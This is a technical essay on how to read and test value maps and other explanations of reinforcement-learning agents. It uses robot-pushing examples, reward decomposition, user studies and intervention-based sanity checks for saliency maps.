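*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) states this problem as a theorem. If a task has more than one optimal policy, nobody can reliably work out from a trained agent's values which later states' rewards went into those values during learning.

A small example shows that a high value does not identify the plan behind it. An agent moves up or down, then moves up or down again, and the task ends. The first move earns no reward. After the second move, the agent receives a reward of 2 if both moves were in the same direction and 1 if they were not. With no discounting, the starting position and both possible first moves have a value of 2. The value at the start is therefore consistent with a plan to go up twice or a plan to go down twice.

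A value map gives each first action its own value, but that value can leave the next action ambiguous. Suppose a push opens a gap between two blocks, and the robot could then grasp either block for the same reward. The push has the same value whichever block the robot grasps next, so its pixel can't show which grasp the push prepares for.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof depends on an exact tie. If going down twice earned 1.9 instead of 2, a greedy agent would go up, and anyone who knew the rules and all the values could trace its route. Trained networks rarely output exact ties. But a reader who has only the map doesn't know where each action leads, so a single number is ambiguous even without a tie. The 0.81, for example, could come from a certain grasp after two slides or a risky grasp now.

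A simulator removes much of this ambiguity. The reader can start from the scene in question, make the push, let the policy continue and watch what follows. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use a full model of the environment to measure how strongly a policy steers towards an event:

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\pi} - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

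Here *P*<sub>π</sub> is the probability that the event happens under the agent's policy, and the other two are the lowest and highest probabilities any reasonable policy could achieve. If the robot's policy opens the way with probability 0.8, and the range is 0.1 to 0.9, then ρ is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of intention only if the agent had enough influence over the event. Even then, a push that opens the way also moves the obstacle, so both events could score highly, and the measure wouldn't show which one the robot was pursuing.

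Values can sometimes even replace the simulator. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same kind of ambiguity. In a maze with a single goal, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the goal. With a discount factor of 0.9, every square three steps away is worth 0.9³, or 0.73, so you can't tell from a move's value which of those squares it leads to. Adding a second goal can distinguish them. If one square is one step from the new goal and another is five steps away, their values for that goal are 0.90 and 0.59.

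Letcher and colleagues prove that values for enough different goals determine a unique model of how actions change the world, and they built a method that extracts this model from an agent's values, policy and reward rules. If every action has a certain outcome and the number of states is finite, one goal with a suitably varied reward is enough. If outcomes are uncertain, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. In practice, four goals were enough to recover accurate dynamics from an agent controlling a simulated arm. The theorem of Yau and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out recovering some explanations after training. However, a pushing robot typically learns from camera images, with uncertain outcomes and one reward rule, so the guarantees don't cover it.

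### When the simulator shows a different future

Yau and colleagues also caution readers who have a simulator that it shows what happens when the agent acts, whereas the agent's values come from what happened in training. The two can differ because training covered too few cases, the learning method has a bias, or the environment has changed since.

Yau and colleagues give the example of a blackjack agent that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded experience. In one position, the agent holds 7 and the dealer shows 5. The agent can take another card ("hit") or stop, and it loses if its total passes 21. The researchers compared a simulation of what follows a hit with a record, built up during training, of the outcomes behind the value of hitting. Going over 21 had too much weight in the record, which explains why the agent stopped too early. The simulation deals from a normal deck, so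 it can't reproduce the misleading experience that lowered the value of hitting.

The simulation is better evidence of what an action will lead to, but the reader needs the record from training to explain why the action has a high value. A mismatch between the two helps to locate a mistake, though not every mismatch is a mistake. When Yau and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, the simulation followed one exact path while the record spread over many states. They attribute the spread to the agent's coarse input, which divided positions and speeds into a few ranges and so left the future uncertain.

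### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues call this record a belief map. Despite its name, it isn't a heatmap of where to act. For a given state and action, it stores how often the agent expects to reach each later state and take each action there, with later visits counted for less. The agent updates it alongside the Q-value:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^{+}) - H(s,a)\,\big], \qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

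The term **1**<sub>s,a</sub> counts one visit to the current state and action. The next term adds the discounted visits expected after the best action in the new state. This is the Q-learning update with visits in place of rewards.

If *R* lists the reward for each state and action, the visits multiplied by the rewards must add up to the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{x,\,b} H(s,a)[x,b]\;R(x,b)$$

In the example of the block against the wall, without a push bonus, the useful push leads to about 0.53 discounted grasp attempts in the open. Each attempt earns 0.9 on average, so the push has a value of 0.53 × 0.9, or about 0.47. In the chain with two routes, the belief map for the starting position shows whether the value of 2 comes from the upper or the lower route.

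Yau and colleagues prove that the equation holds throughout training if the agent stores its values and belief maps in tables that start at zero. Both sides then start equal, and each update keeps them equal. The equation holds even when the Q-value is wrong, so a belief map can explain a mistaken value as well as a correct one.

This ambiguity occurred in an experiment with a simulated taxi that had to fetch a passenger. The best and second-best actions belonged to two different, equally good routes, and comparing the two actions' belief maps showed both routes.

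The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks because they start from random weights. Yau and colleagues trained a separate network to approximate the belief map, and its pictures for the taxi were blurrier but similar. Checking the equation can't fully replace the proof, because a network could pass the check and still be wrong about the expected future. In the chain, a belief map with the wrong route would also give 2 × 1 = 2.

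A complete set of belief maps can also be too large to build. The taxi task has 500 states and six actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs, so its maps would need 3,000 × 3,000 entries. Such tables are impossible for a camera-based robot. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to a few meaningful concepts instead, which for a pushing robot might include "block in the open". In 2024, *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* noted that nobody had shown such methods to work in complex environments, and instead split the Q-value by when each reward is expected. For the useful push, this would show about 0.45 from a grasp at the next step and 0.02 from later attempts.

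### Splitting the value by kind of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), divide the reward into meaningful kinds and learn a separate value for each. The parts add up to the ordinary Q-value:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *c* is a kind of reward, such as the push bonus or the reward for a successful grasp. The table applies this to the block example in which every push that moves something earns a bonus and a new block appears after each successful grasp.

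| Action | Value from push bonuses | Value from grasps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful push | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| Useless push | 0.83 | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| Grasp at the wall | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

An ordinary map would not show where each push's value comes from. The useful push gets 0.17 less from bonuses than the useless one but 0.31 more from grasps, so its higher value comes entirely from the grasps it makes possible. With only one block, the two pushes tie, and all of their value comes from bonuses.

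The training method has to keep the parts consistent. Juozapaitis and colleagues update each part with the action that has the highest *total* value in the next state:

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\,\big[\,r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\,\big], \qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_k Q_k(s',a')$$

When values are stored in a table and the robot has enough experience of every action, the parts provably converge to the correct values for the optimal policy. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, calculates each part using the next action that is best for that part alone. In the table's example, the bonus part would then be based on endless pushing, and the grasp part on grasping as soon as possible. The useful push would get 1.00 + 0.62 = 1.62 instead of 1.28, because the sum combines two futures that can't both happen.

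Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this error in a small grid world. An agent trained with the older method stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the value for gold was computed as if the agent could still collect gold elsewhere first.

The parts can also reveal an unwanted priority. In a simulated moon landing, agents received rewards for landing safely and extra "shaping" rewards for things like approaching the pad and flying slowly. The agents worked well, but the shaping rewards determined almost all their choices, even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most.

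*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the approach to actor-critic agents. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the reward function's code to return each kind of reward separately, so a person doesn't have to do it by hand.

*Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the values of football players' actions into expected future features, such as shot value, and the weight of each feature in the reward. It warns that changing the weights afterwards doesn't show what an agent trained with the new weights would learn. In the single-block example, setting the bonus to zero in the split gives the useful push a value of 0, because the old policy never grasps the block. A robot trained without the bonus would grasp it, and the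 push would have a value of 0.47.

The split also can't distinguish causes that lead to the same kind of reward. If a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal, the split has only one part, which equals the original Q-value.

### Do these explanations help people?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing the value of each kind of reward, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

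People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the control group did, but their predictions were not consistently better. At three decisions, they were the least accurate group and the control group was the most accurate, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. No group's predictions improved over the session.

The bars did help some people find a fault in the agent's values, which included large penalties for attacking its own side even when the action attacked an enemy. The agent had learned the values of its exploratory policy, which sometimes attacked its own side at random. It stopped exploring after training, so these penalties were unwarranted. Only eight participants noticed them, and all eight had seen the bars.

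In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to rank an agent's priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. They analysed answers from 127 people for a driving simulation and 159 for Pacman. In both, people who saw bars for the kinds of reward ranked the priorities significantly better than people who saw only videos. For a driving agent whose two main rewards were close in size, the average success rates were 44% and 55% in the two groups with bars, and 18% and 26% in the two without.

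Septon and colleagues trained their agents with the hybrid reward architecture, so the bars may not have shown the returns the agents would actually collect. The study is good evidence that people can read priorities from bars, but it doesn't test whether the bars are accurate. Ranking priorities is also the task these bars suit best.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes questions with a known answer, such as what the agent will do next or what goal it is pursuing. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used the question about goals in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained Ms. Pacman agents with four reward rules: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. Then 100 people tried to identify an agent's goal from four kinds of explanation, answering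 four questions for each kind.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The expected rewards are the closest of these to a Q-value split by time. They helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified in 50.5% of cases. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the sign alone. For the other goals, accuracy was close to chance.

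People also judged their own understanding poorly. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the description of the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time. So a reader's feeling that a map makes sense is weak evidence that they have read it correctly.

All three studies used games, and none tested a value map drawn over a robot's scene. Separate heatmaps of Q-values for each subtask are somewhat closer to such a map. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, describes one method that produces such heatmaps as hard to interpret and notes that it lacks a user evaluation.

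### Which feature of the scene matters

Belief maps and reward parts describe the predicted future behind a value, but they don't show which feature of the scene led the network to predict it. For example, a belief map might show that the network predicts the robot will get past the red obstacle, but not whether it based this prediction on the obstacle's colour or its position.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied this kind of question without retraining the agent. They changed one thing in a scene and recorded how the predicted value changed. Their agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each scene, with and without a diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both had the highest value in 95.61%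 of cases, compared with 25% by chance. A network that had only linked diamonds with reward would also have given a high value to a diamond without the pickaxe.

The same method showed that the items the agent carries also affect the predicted value. Giving the agent the items of a late stage lowered the value in both early and late scenes for 89.1% of the pairs tested. Each achievement earns its main reward only once, and the critic seems to use the items as a sign of how much reward is left. A low value could therefore reflect a full inventory rather than anything in the surroundings.

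The diamond test supports the claim that the prediction depends on the combination of diamond and pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues go further and conclude that the critic has learned a model of its world, but a network that had only learned to associate this combination with reward would also pass the test, without any representation of how mining works.

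## What published maps of pushing robots support

Naderi and colleagues tested their reading by changing one item in a scene at a time, while Xia and colleagues interpreted their maps by eye. Xia and colleagues show nine camera frames from test episodes of ReLMoGen, each beside a map of predicted values. They call the maps "highly interpretable" because the values peak where an action would be useful, such as on a button or a cabinet door. From the two maps for the task with the red and green obstacles, they conclude that the robot has learned which obstacle can move.

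### The task with two obstacles

In a task from Xia and colleagues, a simulated robot with wheels and an arm has to reach a goal in an office. Two obstacles always block the route, though their positions change from episode to episode. Both are 0.7 m wide, 0.7 m deep and 1.2 m high, about the size of a chair or a small table. The red one weighs 1 kg and the green one 10,000 kg, so the arm can push only the red one aside.

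The robot earns rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, plus a bonus for pushing obstacles. Xia and colleagues don't give the size of the bonus or the exact rule for it. The episode ends if any part of the robot except its arm or gripper hits something, so the robot can't clear the way by driving into an obstacle. A single push covers at most 25 cm, so clearing the way may take several pushes, and the robot has 25 actions in all.

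The network receives a camera image with depth and a local floor plan that the program builds from a laser scan. The program also draws the goal and ten waypoints on the floor plan. The waypoints lie 20 cm apart along the shortest path to the goal. The program calculates this path from the walls alone, so the path can run through an obstacle.

The network's input describes only the present moment, and the network has no memory of earlier steps. If a push leaves the view unchanged, the robot repeats it, whereas a person who pushed the green obstacle and felt no movement would try the red one next. The robot has to pick the right obstacle by its appearance, and anything it has learned about colour must come from training.

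### The readings and the results

The table lists five of the readings beside the robot's results. The version without maps has an actor that outputs one target directly. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The first three rows give the percentage of successful episodes, and the last two give the number of objects per episode that ended within 10 cm of the right position (10 degrees for hinged doors).

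| Task | Reading of the map | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past two obstacles | The robot has learned that only the red obstacle is movable | 58% (2) | 79% (11) |
| Press a button to open a door | The robot has located the button that opens the door | 50% (19) | 73% (21) |
| Push a door open | The robot prefers the part of the door that its arm can reach | 41% (40) | 97% (2) |
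| Close drawers and cabinets | The robot prefers whichever is further open, to collect more reward | 6.10 (1.05) | 4.91 (0.51) |
| Tuck chairs under a table | The robot pushes the most suitable part of the chair | 0.36 (0.06) | 0.11 (0.20) |

The button map is good evidence that the network detects the button, because the map peaks there and the button's position on the wall varies, so the network can't have memorised a spot. The maps are fairly coarse, although Xia and colleagues call the location precise. The camera image is 128 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, and the map has a quarter of that resolution in each direction. From a metre away, the view is 2 m wide, so each of the 32 values in a row covers about 6 cm of wall. The map gives less support to the reading that this is the button "that activates the door". Pressing the button earns its own bonus, so the button could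 be bright on the map even if the network had learned nothing about the door.

In one map of the kitchen, the robot prefers a wide-open drawer to an almost closed cabinet. In another, where the drawer is almost closed, it prefers the cabinet. Together, the maps count against the idea that the network simply assigns higher values to drawers than to cabinets. They don't establish that the robot prefers the wider opening "to harvest more reward", because a wider-open drawer also sticks out further and may be easier to hit.

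The extra reward also gives the robot little reason to close the drawer first. Suppose closing the drawer earns 3, closing the cabinet earns 1, and each takes one push. With a discount factor of 0.99, closing the drawer first is worth 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 3.99, and closing the cabinet first is worth 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. Either way it gets both rewards, so the correct values differ by only half a per cent unless the robot is about to run out of actions.

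The chair maps peak on parts of the backrest, which the caption describes as the most suitable places to push. Yet the robot tucked in only 0.36 chairs per episode, possibly because most of its pushes were too inaccurate for the narrow opening under the table. The backrest may still be the best place available to push, but showing this would require a comparison with pushes elsewhere on the chair, which Xia and colleagues don't report.

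On the door, the brightest area is a part within the arm's reach, but a single frame doesn't show why. The network could have learned about reach from experience, because a push does nothing when the motion planner finds no path to the chosen point. It could also be responding to the part of the door that fills most of the image, which is often the part within reach, or to distance from the hinge, because a door is easier to push far from its hinge.

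### Why the choice of run and frame matters

The 41% average for the door task comes from three runs with very different results. The best run succeeded in 80% of episodes, and the mean and standard deviation imply that the other two reached about 43% and 0%. Xia and colleagues don't identify the run behind the door map or explain how they picked the frames. If the map comes from the best run, it describes a robot that usually gets through the door. But a robot that never gets through might also produce a map that is bright on the door, for instance because it has learned to collect the bonus for pushing the door but then fails to drive into the room.

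The choice of run matters less on the obstacle task, where all three runs with maps scored between about 56% and 60%. Every run of the version without maps scored higher, with the weakest at about 69%.

The version with maps was less successful on the three tasks where the robot had to get past something, so a readable map is no guide to competence. This doesn't show that the maps caused the worse results, because the two versions differ in their learning algorithm and in the form of their actions, and the one with maps did better with drawers and chairs. Xia and colleagues suggest that predicting a value for every pixel helps with precise manipulation but seems to require more training on tasks where a rough push is enough.

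Xia and colleagues don't break down the failures by cause, so their results don't show how often the robot pushed the green obstacle. It may also have hit a wall, run out of actions or chosen pushes that the planner couldn't carry out. In a separate task where the robot only had to drive to a goal, the version with maps succeeded 68% of the time. Trouble with driving could therefore account for most of its failures on the obstacle task too, but we can't safely infer this because the two tasks aren't equally hard. The version without maps did better with obstacles (79%) than on the driving task (72%).

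The success rates also give a rough check on whether the robots use colour. A robot that ignored colour, chose an obstacle by its position and stuck with it would choose the red one about half the time, so it would succeed in at most about half of its episodes. The version with maps succeeded in 58%, only slightly more, although it must have chosen correctly more often than that if it also failed for other reasons. The 79% success rate of the version without maps is stronger evidence that it learned about colour, even though it has no map that could show a bright red obstacle. Neither figure is conclusive, since a robot could recover from a wrong choice if it happened to move and get a different view.

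### One sentence, three claims

According to the caption, the agent "learns only the red obstacle is movable" and therefore predicts a high value on the red obstacle and a low value on the green one. This sentence contains claims about the agent's choice, the outcome and the reason, and the two maps support them to different degrees.

The maps best support the claim about choice. The peak lies on the red obstacle, so if the robot's next action is a push, it should aim there. Whether it pushes at all depends on the 12 driving maps, which the figure leaves out. The caption also doesn't explain how the maps for 12 push directions were combined into one picture, so the brightest pixel may not be the one the robot would choose. With these caveats, the maps support the modest claim that, in these two frames, the robot would choose the red obstacle over the green one if it pushed.

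If the two values are read as predictions of outcome, their order is almost certainly right, but the evidence for this is the obstacles' weights, not the map. The map doesn't show whether the size of the difference is right. A useless push on the green obstacle only delays the best plan by one step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an accurate map would put the green obstacle just 1% below the red one. If the correct value for the red obstacle is 10, the correct value for the green one is 9.9. The published maps are normalised and don't give the range of values, so a dark green obstacle could have a correct value of 9.9 or a badly wrong value of 2. The limit of 25 actions complicates this a little, because a wasted push makes almost no difference early in an episode but near the end could lose the robot the whole reward for reaching the goal. The inputs that Xia and colleagues describe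 include no clock, though, so the network can't distinguish these situations unless the scene gives some hint.

A bright red obstacle doesn't mean that the robot will probably reach the goal. Without the range of values that the colors represent, a reader can't compare the predicted return with what the robot collected, and the robot failed in 42% of all episodes.

The claim about the reason for the predictions is what makes the figure interesting, but it has the least support. The network predicts return, not whether an obstacle is movable, so connecting the two takes an argument, and at least three different arguments fit.

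### Why is the red obstacle bright?

The network may have learned that pushing red things brings a bonus reward. In that case, a patch of red in the image would be enough to raise the predicted value, even if the network had no information about where the obstacle goes or whether the route opens up.

The robot may instead have learned that red things move and green things don't, which is how Xia and colleagues read the maps. This knowledge would be more general, because a robot could use it for other purposes, such as avoiding a red obstacle it shouldn't disturb.

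The network may instead have learned that moving this particular obstacle clears the path to the goal. The value would then depend on the scene's layout as well as the colour, and a red obstacle in a far corner would have no special value.

The maps are consistent with all three explanations, because a network that had learned any one of these rules would have predicted high values in the same places. In training, the red obstacle was always the one that moved, pushing it was the way to earn the bonus, and the obstacles always blocked the route. The robot never encountered a red obstacle that was too heavy to push, a green one that was light enough to push, or a red one that was out of the way.

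Even a perfectly accurate map with a labelled colour bar would not show whether the return comes from bonuses or from reaching the goal. Suppose the return is 10. A useless push on the green obstacle delays it by one step, so the correct values are 10 without the push and 9.9 with it. These values are the same whether the return comes entirely from bonuses, entirely from reaching the goal, or half from each.

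The explanations can also both be true. The robot gets the bonus and, once the way is clear, the reward for reaching the goal, so an accurate value has to include both. The open questions are how much each contributes and which image features the network uses to predict the value.

The second explanation would be easier to examine in a system that predicts movement separately. In the two-map system of Ewerton and colleagues, the map of predicted changes shows whether the network predicts that a push will move anything. ReLMoGen has only value maps, so a reader has to infer movement from predicted return.

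The obstacles' positions, rather than their colour, could also explain these two maps. The network receives the line of waypoints and combines the features of the floor plan with those of the camera image before it predicts any values, so it might favour the red obstacle in a given frame because the line runs through it. It might also favour whichever obstacle is on the left. Two frames are weak evidence against either explanation. If the red obstacle is on the left half the time, a network that always favours the left one will favour red in both of two random frames a quarter of the time, and more often if someone picks frames that illustrate the point. The success rates make a purely colour-blind network less likely, but they don't show how much of the brightness in these maps comes from colour.

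The picture rules out only two possibilities, that the network assigns the two obstacles equal value in these frames and that it assigns the green one a higher value. Ruling out more requires scenes in which colour, weight, bonus and position vary independently.

### Where the paths in Spatial Action Maps come from

One difficulty in reading these maps is that they can contain structure the designers supplied. The waypoints in ReLMoGen are a small example. The vehicle of Wu and colleagues is a clearer one because they measured what happens without the supplied information.

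The hardest room is a square metre with 20 cubes and a divider that spans 80% of its width. To deliver a cube from the far side, the robot has to take it through the gap at the end of the divider. An ordinary path-finding program works out this route, and its result enters the system in three places. A bright band in the value map that runs along the divider, through the gap and on to the receptacle would therefore not by itself show that the network has learned to plan a route.

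The network's input includes two images of shortest-path distances. For example, a spot just under the divider might be 15 cm from the receptacle in a straight line but 155 cm away by the shortest path, while a spot in the gap is 80 cm away by either measure. A network that only gave higher values to shorter path distances would make the gap brighter than the spot under the divider. Its map would brighten steadily along the correct route even though the network had done no planning.

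The program also drives the robot to the pixel the network chooses. A destination on the other side of the divider can have a high value because the program will get the robot there, whether or not the network's output depends on where the gap is.

The third place is the partial reward for moving a cube closer to the receptacle, because the program measures the distance along the shortest path. Suppose a cube lies against the underside of the divider, 40 cm directly below the receptacle, and the gap is further to the left. If the robot pushes the cube 30 cm to the left, the path to the receptacle becomes 30 cm shorter and the robot earns a reward at once. A reward based on straight-line distance would penalise the same push, because it moves the cube from 40 cm to 50 cm away. With the path-based reward, the network can learn to push cubes towards the gap without predicting anything beyond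 the next step. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Wu and colleagues objected that this reward assumes a known distance between the objects and the target, which a robot in a more complex setting may not have.

Wu and colleagues removed these components one at a time and then all together, retraining the system after each change. The table shows how many of the 20 cubes the robot delivered in the room with the divider, as the mean and standard deviation of five training runs.

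| Change to the system | Cubes delivered |
|---|---|
| None | 18.23 ± 0.92 |
| No distances from the robot in the input | 16.87 ± 1.97 |
| No distances to the receptacle in the input | 16.71 ± 1.49 |
| Partial rewards based on straight-line distance | 16.87 ± 1.97 |
| Robot drives in a straight line to its destination | 15.66 ± 1.44 |
| No partial rewards | 12.02 ± 1.08 |
| Straight lines instead of shortest paths throughout | 10.06 ± 0.89 |

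With straight lines throughout, the robot delivered 8.2 fewer cubes, for an average of 10 out of 20. In an example run, it pushed cubes straight towards the receptacle, and those from the lower half of the room piled up against the divider. Because the divider's position is random, about half of the cubes should start on the receptacle's side, so a robot that delivered only those would also average about 10. The average doesn't show which cubes the robot delivered, but it gives little sign that the network learned by itself to find the way round the divider.

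In the room with columns, the same change lowered the score only from 18.29 to 15.63. In the empty room it made no significant difference, since the shortest path there is already a straight line. The supplied paths matter most where a route has to bend, which is also where a bright band on the map would look most like planning. On their project page, Wu and colleagues credit the shortest-path components with letting the robot move easily among obstacles.

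### What the ablation leaves open

The drop from 18.2 to 10.1 doesn't mean that the full network merely copies its input. Removing either distance image alone reduced deliveries by about 1.5 cubes, which is less than or about equal to the spread between training runs. Without the distances to the receptacle, the network still had the overhead picture and the path-based reward, and it learned to deliver nearly 17 cubes. It may have learned to recognise from the picture which places lie on a good route. Made separately, the four changes to the inputs, partial rewards and driving reduced deliveries by a total of 6.8 cubes, somewhat less than the 8.2 when they were made together. This would make sense if one source of path information can partly replace another, but the differences are too small relative to the spread to be sure.

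Each row also describes a newly trained network. The table therefore shows what path information contributes to learning, but it can't show which inputs the finished network in the first row uses when it produces a particular bright band. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the distances help the robot prioritize cubes it can reach without going around large obstacles. If so, the network has learned the useful skill of choosing a destination given the length of each route, but the program works out the routes.

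The variant with 25 cm steps also gives a reason not to read the map as a fixed plan. It delivered fewer cubes, and Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the predicted values are inconsistent between viewpoints, so the robot switches between destinations as it moves. If so, a bright band in one frame may be gone after the robot's next 25 cm step.

The same caution applies to later systems that keep this design. *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation* (2021) extends it to teams of robots, some of which can lift or throw objects. Each robot still drives along a shortest path that a program computes from the robot's own map of obstacles. A high value on the far side of a wall therefore reflects a route that the program found, not the network.

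Bright areas along the outer walls are better candidates for learned strategy, because nobody taught the robot to sweep cubes along them. According to the project page, this works because a wall keeps the cubes in line, while a cube in the open can slip off the blade, especially when the robot pushes a stack of them. The robot also learned to nudge cubes out of corners from the side, or to back up and try another angle. It learned all this in the empty room, where the supplied distances are straight lines and carry no information about whether walls are useful. If the map for that room is bright at the end of a long sweep along a wall, the path-finding program can't explain it, so the network must have learned from its own attempts that such trips are worthwhile. The map doesn't show whether the network relies on the wall, the row of cubes or both.

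## How to test a reading of a value map

A bright wall or a bright red obstacle in a value map can have several explanations, and the map alone can't show which is right. Researchers who study game-playing agents had the same problem with saliency maps. Some tested their readings by intervention, changing the scene or the network to see whether the map and the behaviour changed as they should if the reading is right.

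### What happened when researchers tested saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims tried to explain what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some would be difficult to disprove, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. It's hard to think of an observation that would show there was no misunderstanding.

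The three researchers then tested their own readings on two Atari games. They used versions of the games that let them move objects directly, and the program then redrew the screen as usual.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against rows of bricks. According to a well-known reading, agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around a tunnel. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when researchers slid the bricks to the left, and more salient when they slid them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern, which suggests that the saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

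In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This could mean that the agent used the score to keep track of its route. To test this, the researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The change in behaviour suggests that the score mattered to the agent, but the saliency maps gave almost no indication of how much harm each intervention would do.

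The third reading, based on watching the game, was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance and its salience, and neither did experiments that moved enemies closer or further away. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments. They tested only a few agents, so their results don't show how often such readings fail.

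Researchers can also test a reading by editing the network. In an experiment with another CoinRun agent, researchers traced the critic's predictions back to features in a hidden layer. One feature seemed to detect spinning saws, which the agent has to dodge. They edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to this feature and ran it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies did not increase. This is strong evidence that the feature detects saws, but the reading is incomplete. The unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to saws when the researchers made them invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

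### Comparing with an untrained network

A picture can look like evidence of learning even if it depends little on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working backwards. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal when the learned weights are replaced.

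Simple gradient maps, like the one defined earlier, changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomised. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the numbers no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which involves no learning, produces strikingly similar pictures.

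In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran the same check on agents for four games. They tested five methods that hide parts of the screen and measure how the output changes. One depended much less on the weights of the output layer than a very similar method did. The researchers traced the problem to details of its design and proposed a fix.

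The result of this check can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested networks on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed the check on these pictures. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. Two maps of a picture with just one object can't differ much, so the comparison is more informative when the picture contains several.

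### What carries over to value maps

A value map is the network's output, so there is no need to test whether its numbers depend on the weights. The Amidar result also can't recur in quite the same form, because if a greedy robot changes its action in a given scene, the highest value on its complete map must have moved. A rescaled picture or an incomplete set of maps can still hide that change.

The Breakout result applies to value maps too. A bright area on an object in one scene doesn't show that the network responds to that kind of object, because the brightness could depend on where the object is. Finding out requires moving the object and checking whether it is still bright.

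An untrained network's map shows how much of a value map's appearance comes from the design of the system. A convolutional network with random weights gives different outputs for a coloured box and a bare floor, so its map will usually have some structure around the box. After rescaling, that structure can look as crisp as the structure in a trained network's map. Masks and supplied paths can add more structure.

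Huber and colleagues point out another difficulty, which affects value maps directly. A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is in that situation. Their Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. If a change to the scene makes a pixel darker, that pixel's action may have become worse relative to the others, or the whole situation may have become worse.

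### Stating the reading so that it can fail

Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in a fixed form: something is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For the red and green obstacles, the claim would be that pushes on the red obstacle have higher predicted values because the network has learned that red obstacles can move, so the robot will push a red obstacle when one is in its way.

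A tester also has to decide in advance which result would count against the claim. Suppose the test uses 20 new scenes and the claim passes if the highest push value is on the red obstacle in at least 15 of them. A network equally likely to favour either obstacle would pass only about 2% of the time. That figure no longer holds if the tester chooses the threshold after seeing the maps.

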